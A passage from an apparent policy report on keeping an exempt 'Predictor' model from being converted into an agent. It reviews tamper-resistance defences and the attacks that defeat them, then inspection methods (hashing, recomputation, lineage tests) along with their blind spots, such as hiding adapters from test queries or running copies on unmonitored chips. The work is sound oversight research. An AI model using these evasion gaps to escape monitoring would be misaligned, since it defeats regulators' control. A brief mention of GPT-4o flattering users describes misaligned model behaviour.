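Guarding the weights and limiting further training no longer help once someone hostile has the weights. The developer can then rely only on what it did to the weights beforehand. Tamper resistance in the weights makes unwanted further training fail or take more resources. An exempt Predictor would need it against any training that produces an agent.

Researchers have worked on tamper resistance mainly for language models with public weights. They want a model to keep refusing harmful requests, or to still lack information on subjects such as biological weapons, even after an attacker fine-tunes it. They usually measure an attack by its number of training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples.

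### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Make a temporary copy of the model and fine-tune it on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
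2. Measure how much the copy has learned. The tamper-resistance loss is low if the copy still can't tell how the dangerous text continues and spreads its probability evenly over the possible next words.
3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would lower that loss.
4. Make that change to the original model instead, along with a change that preserves its performance on ordinary text, and discard the copy.

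In the biology experiments, the training minimised this sum:

total loss = 4 × (loss after simulated attacks) + (loss on ordinary text)

The fourth step is an approximation. An exact calculation would trace how each original weight affects the copy through all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible.

The choice of loss in the second step was crucial. Earlier researchers had tried to maximize the attacker's own loss, but a model trained that way raised it only for the first few steps of an attack before the attacker recovered. Rewarding uncertainty instead hindered the simulated attacker throughout.

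Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, using multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5%, and the TAR model averaged 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks. The model with the next best defence averaged 61.3%. But TAR lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

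In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) tried to make the attack ruin the model. For any batch of data, one direction of weight change lowers the loss fastest. Their method, SEAM, trains the model until that direction for harmful data is roughly opposite to that for ordinary data. It compares the two by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and −1 if they are opposite.

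If the cosine is −0.8 and both losses are equally sensitive to changes in the weights, a small step that lowers the loss on harmful data by 0.01 raises the loss on ordinary data by 0.008. An attacker who keeps training on harmful data ends up with a model that does everything badly. In tests on Llama 2, the most intensive harmful fine-tuning cut the average score for general ability from about 51% to below 30%. Harmless fine-tuning still worked almost as well as before.

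### What independent testers found

The inventors of a defence choose which attacks to test it against, and other researchers have usually found it weaker than its inventors reported. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review that Bengio co-authored, found that inventors often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, while independent testers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. The review first circulated in 2025, and more recent tests are no more encouraging.

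In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to eight billion weights, including five models with extra defences. They ran nine kinds of attack on each model, tried 40 settings for each attack, and kept the setting that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general test by more than a tenth. Without that condition, they might have counted an attack as successful when it left a model that complied with every request but was too damaged to help anyone.

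Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as vulnerable. The researchers also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full-strength attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack, which ran for at most 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore protect against accidents, but not against a determined builder.

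*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that two simple methods can bypass TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning. The models answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests in most tests before the attacks, and between 16% and 96% afterwards. The defences had suppressed the harmful answers without removing the underlying knowledge from the weights.

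Kuo and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, which is closer to what a conversion involves. The undefended model then answered 76.6% of harmful requests, the SEAM model 73.4% and the TAR model 50.4%. They don't report the models' general ability after this attack, so it's unclear whether the SEAM model partly collapsed, as its inventors intended.

TAR did best in this comparison, but in all three sets of tests it made the model much less capable:

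| Tests by | After further training, without → with TAR | General ability, without → with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Weapons-related biology questions: 70.5% → 35.2% correct | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Highest harmfulness score: 0.88 → 0.76 | 45% → 18% |
| Kuo and colleagues | Harmful requests answered: 76.6% → 50.4% | 68.0% → 47.4% |

A chatbot's developer might accept some of this loss, but accurate answers are the only thing a Predictor has to offer.

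Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted how many training steps an attacker needs to undo a safeguard. At four of their five training settings, a TAR model again answered more than 60% of the biology questions correctly after 66 to 126 steps. A model whose safeguard wasn't designed to resist tampering needed 20 to 33. TAR therefore made the attack about two and a half to four times as long. At the fifth setting, the TAR model had still not passed 60% after 510 steps, but an attacker would choose a different setting.

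### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A model can't easily recover knowledge it never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full dataset and some on a version without texts about dangerous biology. A program first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents for the main part of training. In another version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

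The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with the best defences added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the other defences but didn't bring the dangerous knowledge back in the filtered models.

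But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it. It did well on 1,000 questions when each came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. A further defence prevented this, but no model the researchers tested withstood the abstracts and fine-tuning together.

Filtering has worked less well in other cases. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science can give lasting protection, but removing a niche topic or examples of a simple tendency, such as toxic language, does not. Some models trained on biological data have partly regained abilities that their developers tried to prevent by leaving data out.

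Even 10,000 steps is not much training. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Each of the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $70 at $2 per chip-hour. The cheapest conversion in the earlier estimate uses 770 million tokens, two and a half times as many as these attacks. So someone building an agent would train beyond the tested range even without trying to overcome a defence.

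O'Brien and colleagues reply that good data may be harder to get than computing power. Their dangerous-biology dataset, its test questions and related material cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle hardly exists for agents, because the SERA team's records are already public.

### Why agency is harder to remove

The defences described so far protect a model's refusals or keep it ignorant of a narrow subject. An agent relies on much broader knowledge of what people do and what happens as a result, and a Predictor needs the same knowledge to make forecasts.

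To use TAR, a developer has to separate what the model must not learn from what it should keep. This is fairly easy for texts about dangerous viruses, but harder for records of people's actions, such as one in which an engineer runs a test, reads the error message and edits a file. A good Predictor should be able to forecast that edit, because it is a fact about what someone did. A builder who wants an agent to imitate the engineer trains on the same record, with the same loss. If the weights resisted learning from such records, the Predictor would probably also be worse at forecasting what people do.

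SEAM has a similar difficulty because it requires agent training and predictive training to change the weights in opposite directions. Cursor's experiment, in which better predictors of code became better agents, suggests that the two normally change them in similar directions. A developer might be able to make the directions opposite, but the model would probably lose some accuracy.

Omitting material from the training data is even more damaging. A builder can add back any missing records of AI agents, so the developer would have to keep the Predictor from learning anything about how people pursue goals. That would mean removing most of history, medicine, economics and the news. The remaining model could perhaps predict the weather, but it couldn't predict how a hospital's patients would respond to a treatment plan, and its guardrail couldn't estimate what someone would do with a dangerous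 answer.

A more limited aim would be to leave out the goals but keep the knowledge, which is roughly the purpose of contextualization. But O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and not for tendencies that require no particular knowledge, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They did not study agency, but if pursuing a goal is also such a tendency, a Predictor with no goals could quickly acquire one in further training. A complicated plan does require knowledge, but a good Predictor would already have most of it.

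Omitting knowledge from training could still make a converted agent less dangerous. A Predictor for weather and crop forecasts doesn't need to know how to modify a virus, and an agent built from it would start without that knowledge. The agent could get some of it from documents it looks up, as the filtered models did from an abstract they were given. Omission also conflicts with the guardrail, which in LawZero's toxin example has to recognise that an answer could help someone poison people. Knowing nothing about toxins makes a Predictor less useful to a poisoner but also worse at judging when to withhold an answer.

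### Blocking reinforcement learning

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to blocking the kind of training that makes agents. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of a model's attempts over others, so the attempts have to differ. The method therefore trains a model to give nearly the same safe answer every time it receives a harmful request. It also adds small random disturbances to the probabilities of unlikely words. The disturbances have little effect in normal use, but they grow and disrupt the model's answers if an attacker trains the model to use those words.

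Feng and colleagues tested this defence on three language models with four versions of reinforcement learning. It reduced harmfulness after the attack by an average of 52.4%, compared with 6.4% for earlier defences, and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by only 0.3%.

But the method blocks only training on harmful requests, and deliberately leaves the model open to harmless training. A builder who rewards a model for booking flights or selling insurance would count as a harmless user, although the result is an agent. Feng and colleagues also assume that the attacker lacks the resources to put a freshly pre-trained model through all of its later training, but that training is much of the work of converting a Predictor. They combine their method with defences such as SEAM to cover builders who fine-tune the model on examples before using rewards.

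Extending the method to every possible action would ruin a Predictor, because preventing variety would require it to give one option almost all of the probability. It could then no longer report an estimate that an action has a 30% chance of being someone's next step.

### Slowing down all training

One advantage of an exempt Predictor over an ordinary open model is that its users don't need to be able to train it. The developer could release only a version that resists all training, and keep an unprotected copy in custody for its own updates. The developer would then not have to decide which kinds of training produce an agent.

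Rosati and colleagues describe such a method. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies a number by 2 and the next multiplies it by 3, so the result is six times the input. If the developer changes the multipliers to 2,000 and 0.003, the result stays the same. But a change of 0.001 in the second multiplier now alters the result by twice the input, a thousand times as much as before. Training must make far smaller adjustments to avoid overshooting, so it takes longer. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. In the best case for the attacker, the number of training steps grows with the square root of the curvature, so raising the curvature ten-thousandfold would require about a hundred times as many steps.

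The method leaves the model's predictions intact, which suits a Predictor. But Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough about it can restore the normal training speed by proportionately increasing the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training. They recommend this kind of defence for preventing accidental misuse and conclude that stopping informed attackers will require something different. The method might still suit a university that holds an exempt model under licence, where the main worry is a careless researcher.

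Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, could in theory be stronger. The developer would release an encrypted model, and only the developer could encrypt questions for it. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. The 100-billion-weight Predictor in the earlier estimates is more than a thousand times too large.

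### What extra cost and delay would be worth

Tamper resistance can be useful without being unbreakable. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this sufficiently burdensome. If a custodian is monitoring the weights, slowing down a conversion could give the custodian time to notice and intervene.

The cheapest conversion described earlier took 375 chip-hours and cost $750. If a defence tripled the computation needed, as TAR roughly did for dangerous biology, twenty chips would take 56 hours instead of 19, and the cost would rise to $2,250. Inspectors expelled from a data centre would have an extra day and a half before the conversion finished. If the defence multiplied the computation by 22, the conversion would pass the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP. If it multiplied the computation by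 100, the same twenty chips would take 78 days, long enough for a government to respond to a theft, but a state with 10,000 chips would still need less than four hours.

The benefit would also shrink over time. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold each year, that fall would offset a hundredfold increase in a little over four years. This delay helps most while the weights are in custody and few people could have taken them. Once the weights are public, anyone who overcomes the defence can publish the converted model, so nobody else has to repeat the work.

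Someone with a protected copy could also leave it unchanged and train a separate agent on its answers. Running the Predictor for the plan with three million queries would take only about $1,000 of computing. A defence that makes retraining cost $75,000 would therefore push many builders toward this method. The defence would still help, because the new agent would have to start from a weaker model and would learn only what it could from the answers.

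### A test of tamper resistance

A convincing test would need two versions of a small Predictor, one with the defence and one without. Independent teams would receive both versions and a full description of the defence, since a thief might have that too. They would try to turn each version into an agent using imitation, rewards and adapters. They could also replace the last layer, which none of the tests described here included. As in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, they would search over many settings and report the best attack they found.

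The main result would be the ratio of the lowest costs of bringing the two versions to the same level of agent skill. A regulator using the MIRI threshold could set a minimum ratio of 22 for the example Predictor before the test began. It should also require that the defence not make the forecasts noticeably less accurate or less well calibrated. The teams would need budgets well above the cost implied by the required ratio, because a defence that survives $500 worth of attacks may fail at $5,000.

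A third comparison, with an open-weight language model, would show whether a builder has any reason to overcome the defence at all.

The teams should report separately what they spent on finding a successful attack and what it would cost to repeat it. The first figure matters for weights in custody, since a thief may have to find an attack alone. For leaked or published weights, the regulator should use the second figure, because it has to assume that somebody will share the method.

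## Detecting that a model has been changed

A defence that slows a conversion helps only if somebody notices the conversion in time. If a known holder, such as the developer or a licensed hospital, runs the Predictor, the regulator can require access to the machines and records. A previously unknown company selling an agent has no duty to give that access, and an inspector first has to find out whether the agent was made from the exempt Predictor.

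### Hashing everything the server loads

Besides the exempt Predictor's own file, the server loads the Explainer's weights, the Scaffold with its harm threshold, a settings file and the program that runs them. The inspector needs a list with the hash of every approved component, because adding an undeclared adapter doesn't change the hash of the Predictor's file. Any loaded component that isn't on the list counts as a change.

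The inspector needs hashes of what is in the chips' memory, not just of the files on disk, because a server can store the approved weights and load others. Servers often rearrange weights as they load them, for example by splitting each matrix across eight chips, and then the hashes won't match those of the original files. The inspector can get the right hashes for comparison by loading the approved files with the approved program on a trusted machine and hashing that machine's memory.

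Memory also holds customers' questions and half-finished calculations, which change constantly and so have no fixed hash. An adapter for one large matrix takes up about half a megabyte, so someone could easily hide one among them. The adapter would have no effect unless the running program had instructions to use it. Checking the program's hash is therefore as important as checking the hash of the weights, and the approved program should reject any adapter that isn't on the list.

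The holder's software could also report the expected hashes regardless of what is in memory. Some chips can measure what they have loaded and sign the result with a key that the holder can't read, so the inspector has to trust the chip's maker instead of the holder. Even an accurate hash only shows what was loaded when it was taken, and the holder could load something else an hour later.

### Recomputing answers

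In recomputation, the inspector takes a question from the holder's log, runs it through the certified weights on a trusted machine, and compares the result with the logged answer.

The two will not always agree exactly, even if the holder is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down both times. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model received the same input 1,000 times, always chose the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs.

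The Predictor outputs a single number, so the inspector can set a tolerance. Two untampered machines running the same model might output 5.00% and 5.01%. The inspector would run the certified model on several such machines, measure how much their outputs differ, and flag only larger differences.

The Explainer's text is harder to compare, because language models choose each token partly at random. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the software adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an inspector who knows the seed can repeat the choice. If the inspector's highest total is 7.31 and the logged token's total is 7.30, rounding could explain the difference. If the logged token's total were 4.20, the inspector would have good reason to suspect a different model.

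Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three language models with 8 to 30 billion weights. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With false alarms limited to 1%, 300 tokens were almost always enough to identify a model compressed to four bits per weight. Identifying subtler faults took a few thousand tokens.

For the largest of the three, ordinary differences between two types of chip hid the smallest faults, but the inspector could find these faults by using the same chips and software as the provider. Results from one popular software library also differed from those of another by about as much as a real fault changed them. An exemption should therefore name the chips and software that the holder may use. On fixed hardware, suitable software can make the results identical every time, so any difference would indicate a fault.

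These tests covered compression, wrong seeds and errors in choosing tokens, but not further training. Compression slightly changes nearly every answer. An adapter that turns a Predictor into an agent might greatly change its answers about actions but barely change its weather forecasts, so the tests' error rates may not apply to such an adapter.

The inspector also needs the certified weights, but each extra copy adds to the risk of theft. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a separate verification server, which the holder or custodian could keep in the same secure facility. They designed it to catch a thief who controls the main server and hides pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. For one model they tested, they estimate that rechecking answers would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte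 model from about a day to more than 200 days.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to check a model by loading only part of it at a time. For every request, the provider records the values passed between blocks of layers, along with their hashes. The checker then loads one block into sealed hardware, reruns it and compares the result with the recorded values.

### How many answers to recheck

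Suppose a Predictor service handles 10 million requests and a changed model secretly answers *n* of them. If the inspector rechecks each answer with probability *r*, the chance of drawing at least one changed answer is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

| Answers from the changed model | Recheck 1 in 10,000 | Recheck 1 in 1,000 | Recheck 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
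| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If 10,000 answers have been changed, the inspector has a 63% chance of catching the holder by rechecking about 1,000 answers, and is nearly certain to catch it by rechecking about 10,000. The total number of requests affects the inspector's workload but not the chance of catching the holder. A holder that uses the changed model for a single task of 50 steps will probably escape at either level of rechecking.

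These figures depend on three assumptions. One is that the inspector chooses log entries at random and the holder can't predict which ones. The holder should hand over a hash of each day's log before the inspector chooses, so that it can't alter the entries afterwards without being detected. Sending test questions would be a poor substitute, because a holder that recognises them can answer them with the certified model.

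The log must also be complete. If the holder leaves out the 10,000 changed answers, the inspector can't sample any of them. An independent count of network traffic could reveal the gap, and customers could send the inspector copies of some answers to compare with the log. Neither check would help if the developer runs the changed model for its own use on a machine that the inspector doesn't know about.

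Finally, the calculation assumes that the change shows in every answer. If it shows in only one answer in ten, rechecking 1 in 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of detecting the change within 10,000 answers, instead of more than 99.9%.

Rechecking can also flag honest answers. If the tolerance flags 1% of them, rechecking 10,000 answers produces about 100 false alarms, while on average only ten of the answers come from the changed model. The inspector can tell the false alarms from the real ones by rerunning the flagged answers on the holder's type of chip, with software that gives identical results every time.

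An inspector could afford to recompute all of a Predictor's answers. At the speed and price used in the earlier estimates, rechecking 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $3 for the 100-billion-weight Predictor, and rechecking all 10 million would cost about $3,200. Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to check only a sample, since a hospital's questions contain patient records that the inspector would otherwise have to read or store.

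### Checks by query alone

An inspector who can only send questions to a model can still detect some changes to it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a language model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Averaging over repeated requests revealed changes as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per model at the prices used in the paper. A Predictor already returns probabilities, so an inspector could run a similar check by sending it the same few statements every hour, as long as the service doesn't round its answers too coarsely.

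Adapters were harder to detect than full fine-tuning with every method tested. On the smallest model, one step of adapter training changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of full fine-tuning, and 256 adapter steps changed them about as much as a single full step. Turning a Predictor into an agent takes thousands of examples, so even an adapter might become detectable. But the holder could switch the adapter on only for chosen requests and leave it off for the inspector's statements, which would then always get the original model's answers.

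A mismatch can have causes other than retraining. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but their method can't distinguish new weights from new chips or software. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites another test, in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with those from the published weights. Cheaper, compressed versions could explain many such cases. If an exempt service behaved like this, the regulator could at least demand an explanation.

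Audits of a model's behaviour or internal workings can add evidence, but they also have limits. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an AI reviewer flagged none of 48 adapters with hidden triggers when given a summary of the weight changes, but flagged 41 of them when given a comparison of outputs.

### Tracing an agent from its weights

When an unknown party offers an agent, an inspector can't use a hash to tell whether it was built from an exempted model, because retraining changes the file. A lineage test looks for similarities that survive retraining. The evidence can be very strong if the inspector has the agent's weights, perhaps because the seller published them or a court ordered their release.

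The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the arbitrary order of the units inside a neural network. Training starts from random weights, so the 17th unit in a layer of one model would resemble the 17th unit in a separately trained model only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order. The test matches each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the matches follow the original order. A random matching of just ten units would follow that order about once in 3.6 million attempts, and real layers have thousands of units.

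From this, Zhu and colleagues calculate an exact p-value, the probability that independently trained models would match at least this well. It remains valid when both models learned from the same data, so the test shouldn't mistake a rival's Predictor for a copy for that reason alone. The test found all 69 related pairs among 21 models of the same design. One of the related models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, about a thousand times as many as in the smallest conversion in the earlier estimate. The test also confirmed that the leaked Mistral model was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

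Someone who knows about the test can defeat it by shuffling the model's units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches up the two models' units. Unlike the first, it doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs behaved like p-values, and it identified every related pair they tried. It still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it can identify which parts of a model came from another. This would be useful if a builder had replaced the Predictor's last layer to make it write text.

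Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AWM*, report that another test achieved perfect scores and ran in under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics chip. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared that test and others on more than 110 pairs of models. The tests identified models built from the same weights, but did poorly at distinguishing unrelated models from models of different sizes that one company had trained separately.

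That weakness matters less for an exemption, because a smaller Predictor trained from scratch doesn't descend from the larger one. Chen and colleagues' own method, which compares how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer, gave these sibling models scores between those of unrelated models and those of descendants. A regulator could use it to avoid accusing someone of retraining an exempt model when they had trained a similar one from scratch.

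### Tracing an agent without its weights

Most sellers of a suspicious agent would only let others query it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses queries to look for mistakes that the agent inherited from the original model. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model answers wrongly, confidently and in the same way whatever the order of the options, and it excludes questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. The agent answers each question with the options in four different orders, and the score is the share of its answers that repeat the original model's mistake.

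One test for whether two language models are related was evaluated on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. With false positives limited to 1%, it identified 87.8% of the related pairs, while four earlier methods identified between 7% and 19%. It also did well when the suspect model used different instructions or settings.

A 1% false-positive rate is still too high for a test used on every agent. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 agents, of which five descend from the Predictor. The test would flag four or five of those and about ten of the others, so roughly two thirds of the flagged agents would be false positives. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the scores as the only basis for enforcement. A regulator would do better to use them to decide whose weights to request.

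They also assume that the seller doesn't try to evade the test. The questions come from a public collection, so a builder could train the agent to answer that collection differently. The regulator could write private questions instead. But a very accurate Predictor might make few confident mistakes to choose from, and nobody has tried the method on a Scientist AI.

If the inspector kept the training record, the test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is probably the better choice. Models memorize texts from late in training slightly better than texts from early in training. The inspector measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the Predictor's training data, and checks whether these probabilities rise with the texts' position in the training order. Because that order was random,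 an independently trained model should show no such pattern, and the inspector can calculate the probability of a false accusation.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion weights. For all but six, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less. They could also link text to a model without querying the model. This took a few hundred tokens if they repeated the last stage of the original model's training several times on reshuffled data, which would take a lot of compute for a large Predictor. Without the retraining, they needed several hundred thousand tokens. An inspector could use this method if a hidden agent's messages were the only trace of it.

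### Heavy changes, merging and distillation

Heavy modification weakens some tests much more than others. *SRAF* (2025) describes a test that uses unusual prompts to make the original model give a chosen reply, which a descendant may repeat. On three heavily modified models, prompts tuned only on the original worked 8% to 18% of the time. Also tuning them on related models raised this to between 54% and 72%.

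An agent made by merging the weights of several models has more than one parent, so a test that reports only the closest match could miss the exempt Predictor. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly tests whether any remaining candidate is more similar to the suspect model than expected. The method produces a list that should contain every true parent, at a confidence level chosen in advance.

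The developer could also plant a mark during training. The mark in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) survived every kind of fine-tuning tested, while two earlier marks did not. But unlike naturally occurring traces, a mark would have to distort some of a Predictor's probabilities and would require the regulator to approve the training that adds it.

These methods don't reliably detect an agent trained on the Predictor's answers, a process called distillation. Zhu and colleagues count such an agent as independent because its training started from different random weights. Zhang and colleagues include models they label "distilled", but their test tries to identify the model each one started from, not the teacher whose answers it learned from. An inspector who suspects distillation would probably learn more from the Predictor's query logs than from the agent.

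### After a detection

When a recomputed answer doesn't match, the inspector should copy the logs and the contents of memory before asking the holder for an explanation. The inspector should then repeat the comparison on matching hardware, which might take an hour. If the mismatch persists, the regulator should suspend the exemption for that deployment without waiting to learn why the model changed.

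The holder can then return to the latest saved weights that passed both the hash check and recomputation. A hospital that depends on the forecasts would get them back within hours if the holder kept that copy ready. The inspector should seal the changed version as evidence and delete it only after the investigation. Customers also need to know that every answer since the last successful check is in doubt.

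A holder can restore an earlier version of a model only while it controls the model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights.

Investigators should next trace copies of the changed model. The custody log shows who loaded the changed weights and where the weights went. Investigators should also search for adapters, including in backups and on employees' computers, and for models trained on the changed version's answers. If they find a copy outside custody, restoring the original server doesn't end the danger.

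Before restoring the exemption, the inspector should hash the whole system again, recompute a fresh sample of answers and confirm that the holder has fixed whatever allowed the change. If the holder wants to keep the changed weights, it should apply for a new exemption and show how it trained them.

The order is different when the evidence starts with an outside agent. A positive result from querying the agent justifies asking for its weights, and a match in the weights shows that a copy of the Predictor leaked. The Predictor still in custody may be unchanged, but the regulator should suspend its exemption until the holder finds the leak. Suspension can prevent another theft, but stopping the agent requires action against whoever runs it.

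### How often to check, and who pays

In the earlier estimate, the conversion that needed the least compute took less than 19 hours on twenty chips, so a monthly inspection could leave an agent running for weeks. Inspections at fixed times are also easy to prepare for. An automatic system that hashes memory at random moments, on average four times a day, has a 63% chance of catching a swap that lasts six hours. Increasing the average to twelve checks a day raises this chance to 95%.

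Recomputation can run continuously on each day's log. People need to visit perhaps twice a year, and after every declared change, to look for machines the automatic checks don't cover. Lineage tests make sense when a surprisingly capable agent appears without a plausible account of its training.

Most of the cost would be staff. The verification server for the example Predictor needs about four 80-gigabyte chips, which cost $70,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour. One inspector costs $240,000 a year at the engineer's rate used earlier, $20,000 a month. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per service per year, so a regulator watching 100 similar services could expect about 86 alarms a year. The inspector would have to investigate each one to learn whether a software update caused it.

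The holder should pay for routine checks because it profits from the exemption. It should pay the regulator, which then chooses the inspector, because an inspector whom the holder hires and can dismiss has a reason to overlook problems. A flat fee would be trivial for a large company but could prevent a university from holding the model, so the fee could depend on how many requests the holder serves. Governments would probably have to fund lineage tests on unknown agents, because there is no obvious customer to charge.

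### What stays invisible

Hashing and recomputation can't detect an agent that someone builds around an unchanged Predictor, because the Predictor did produce the logged answers. Only the pattern of questions put to the Predictor might reveal their purpose.

A private copy is even harder to find. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Those methods suit large data centres, but the compressed version of the 100-billion-weight Predictor fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. A thief could convert the model on a few unmonitored chips, run the agent on one of them and never offer it to anyone else. The inspector would then not know of any server to hash, logs to sample or agent to query.
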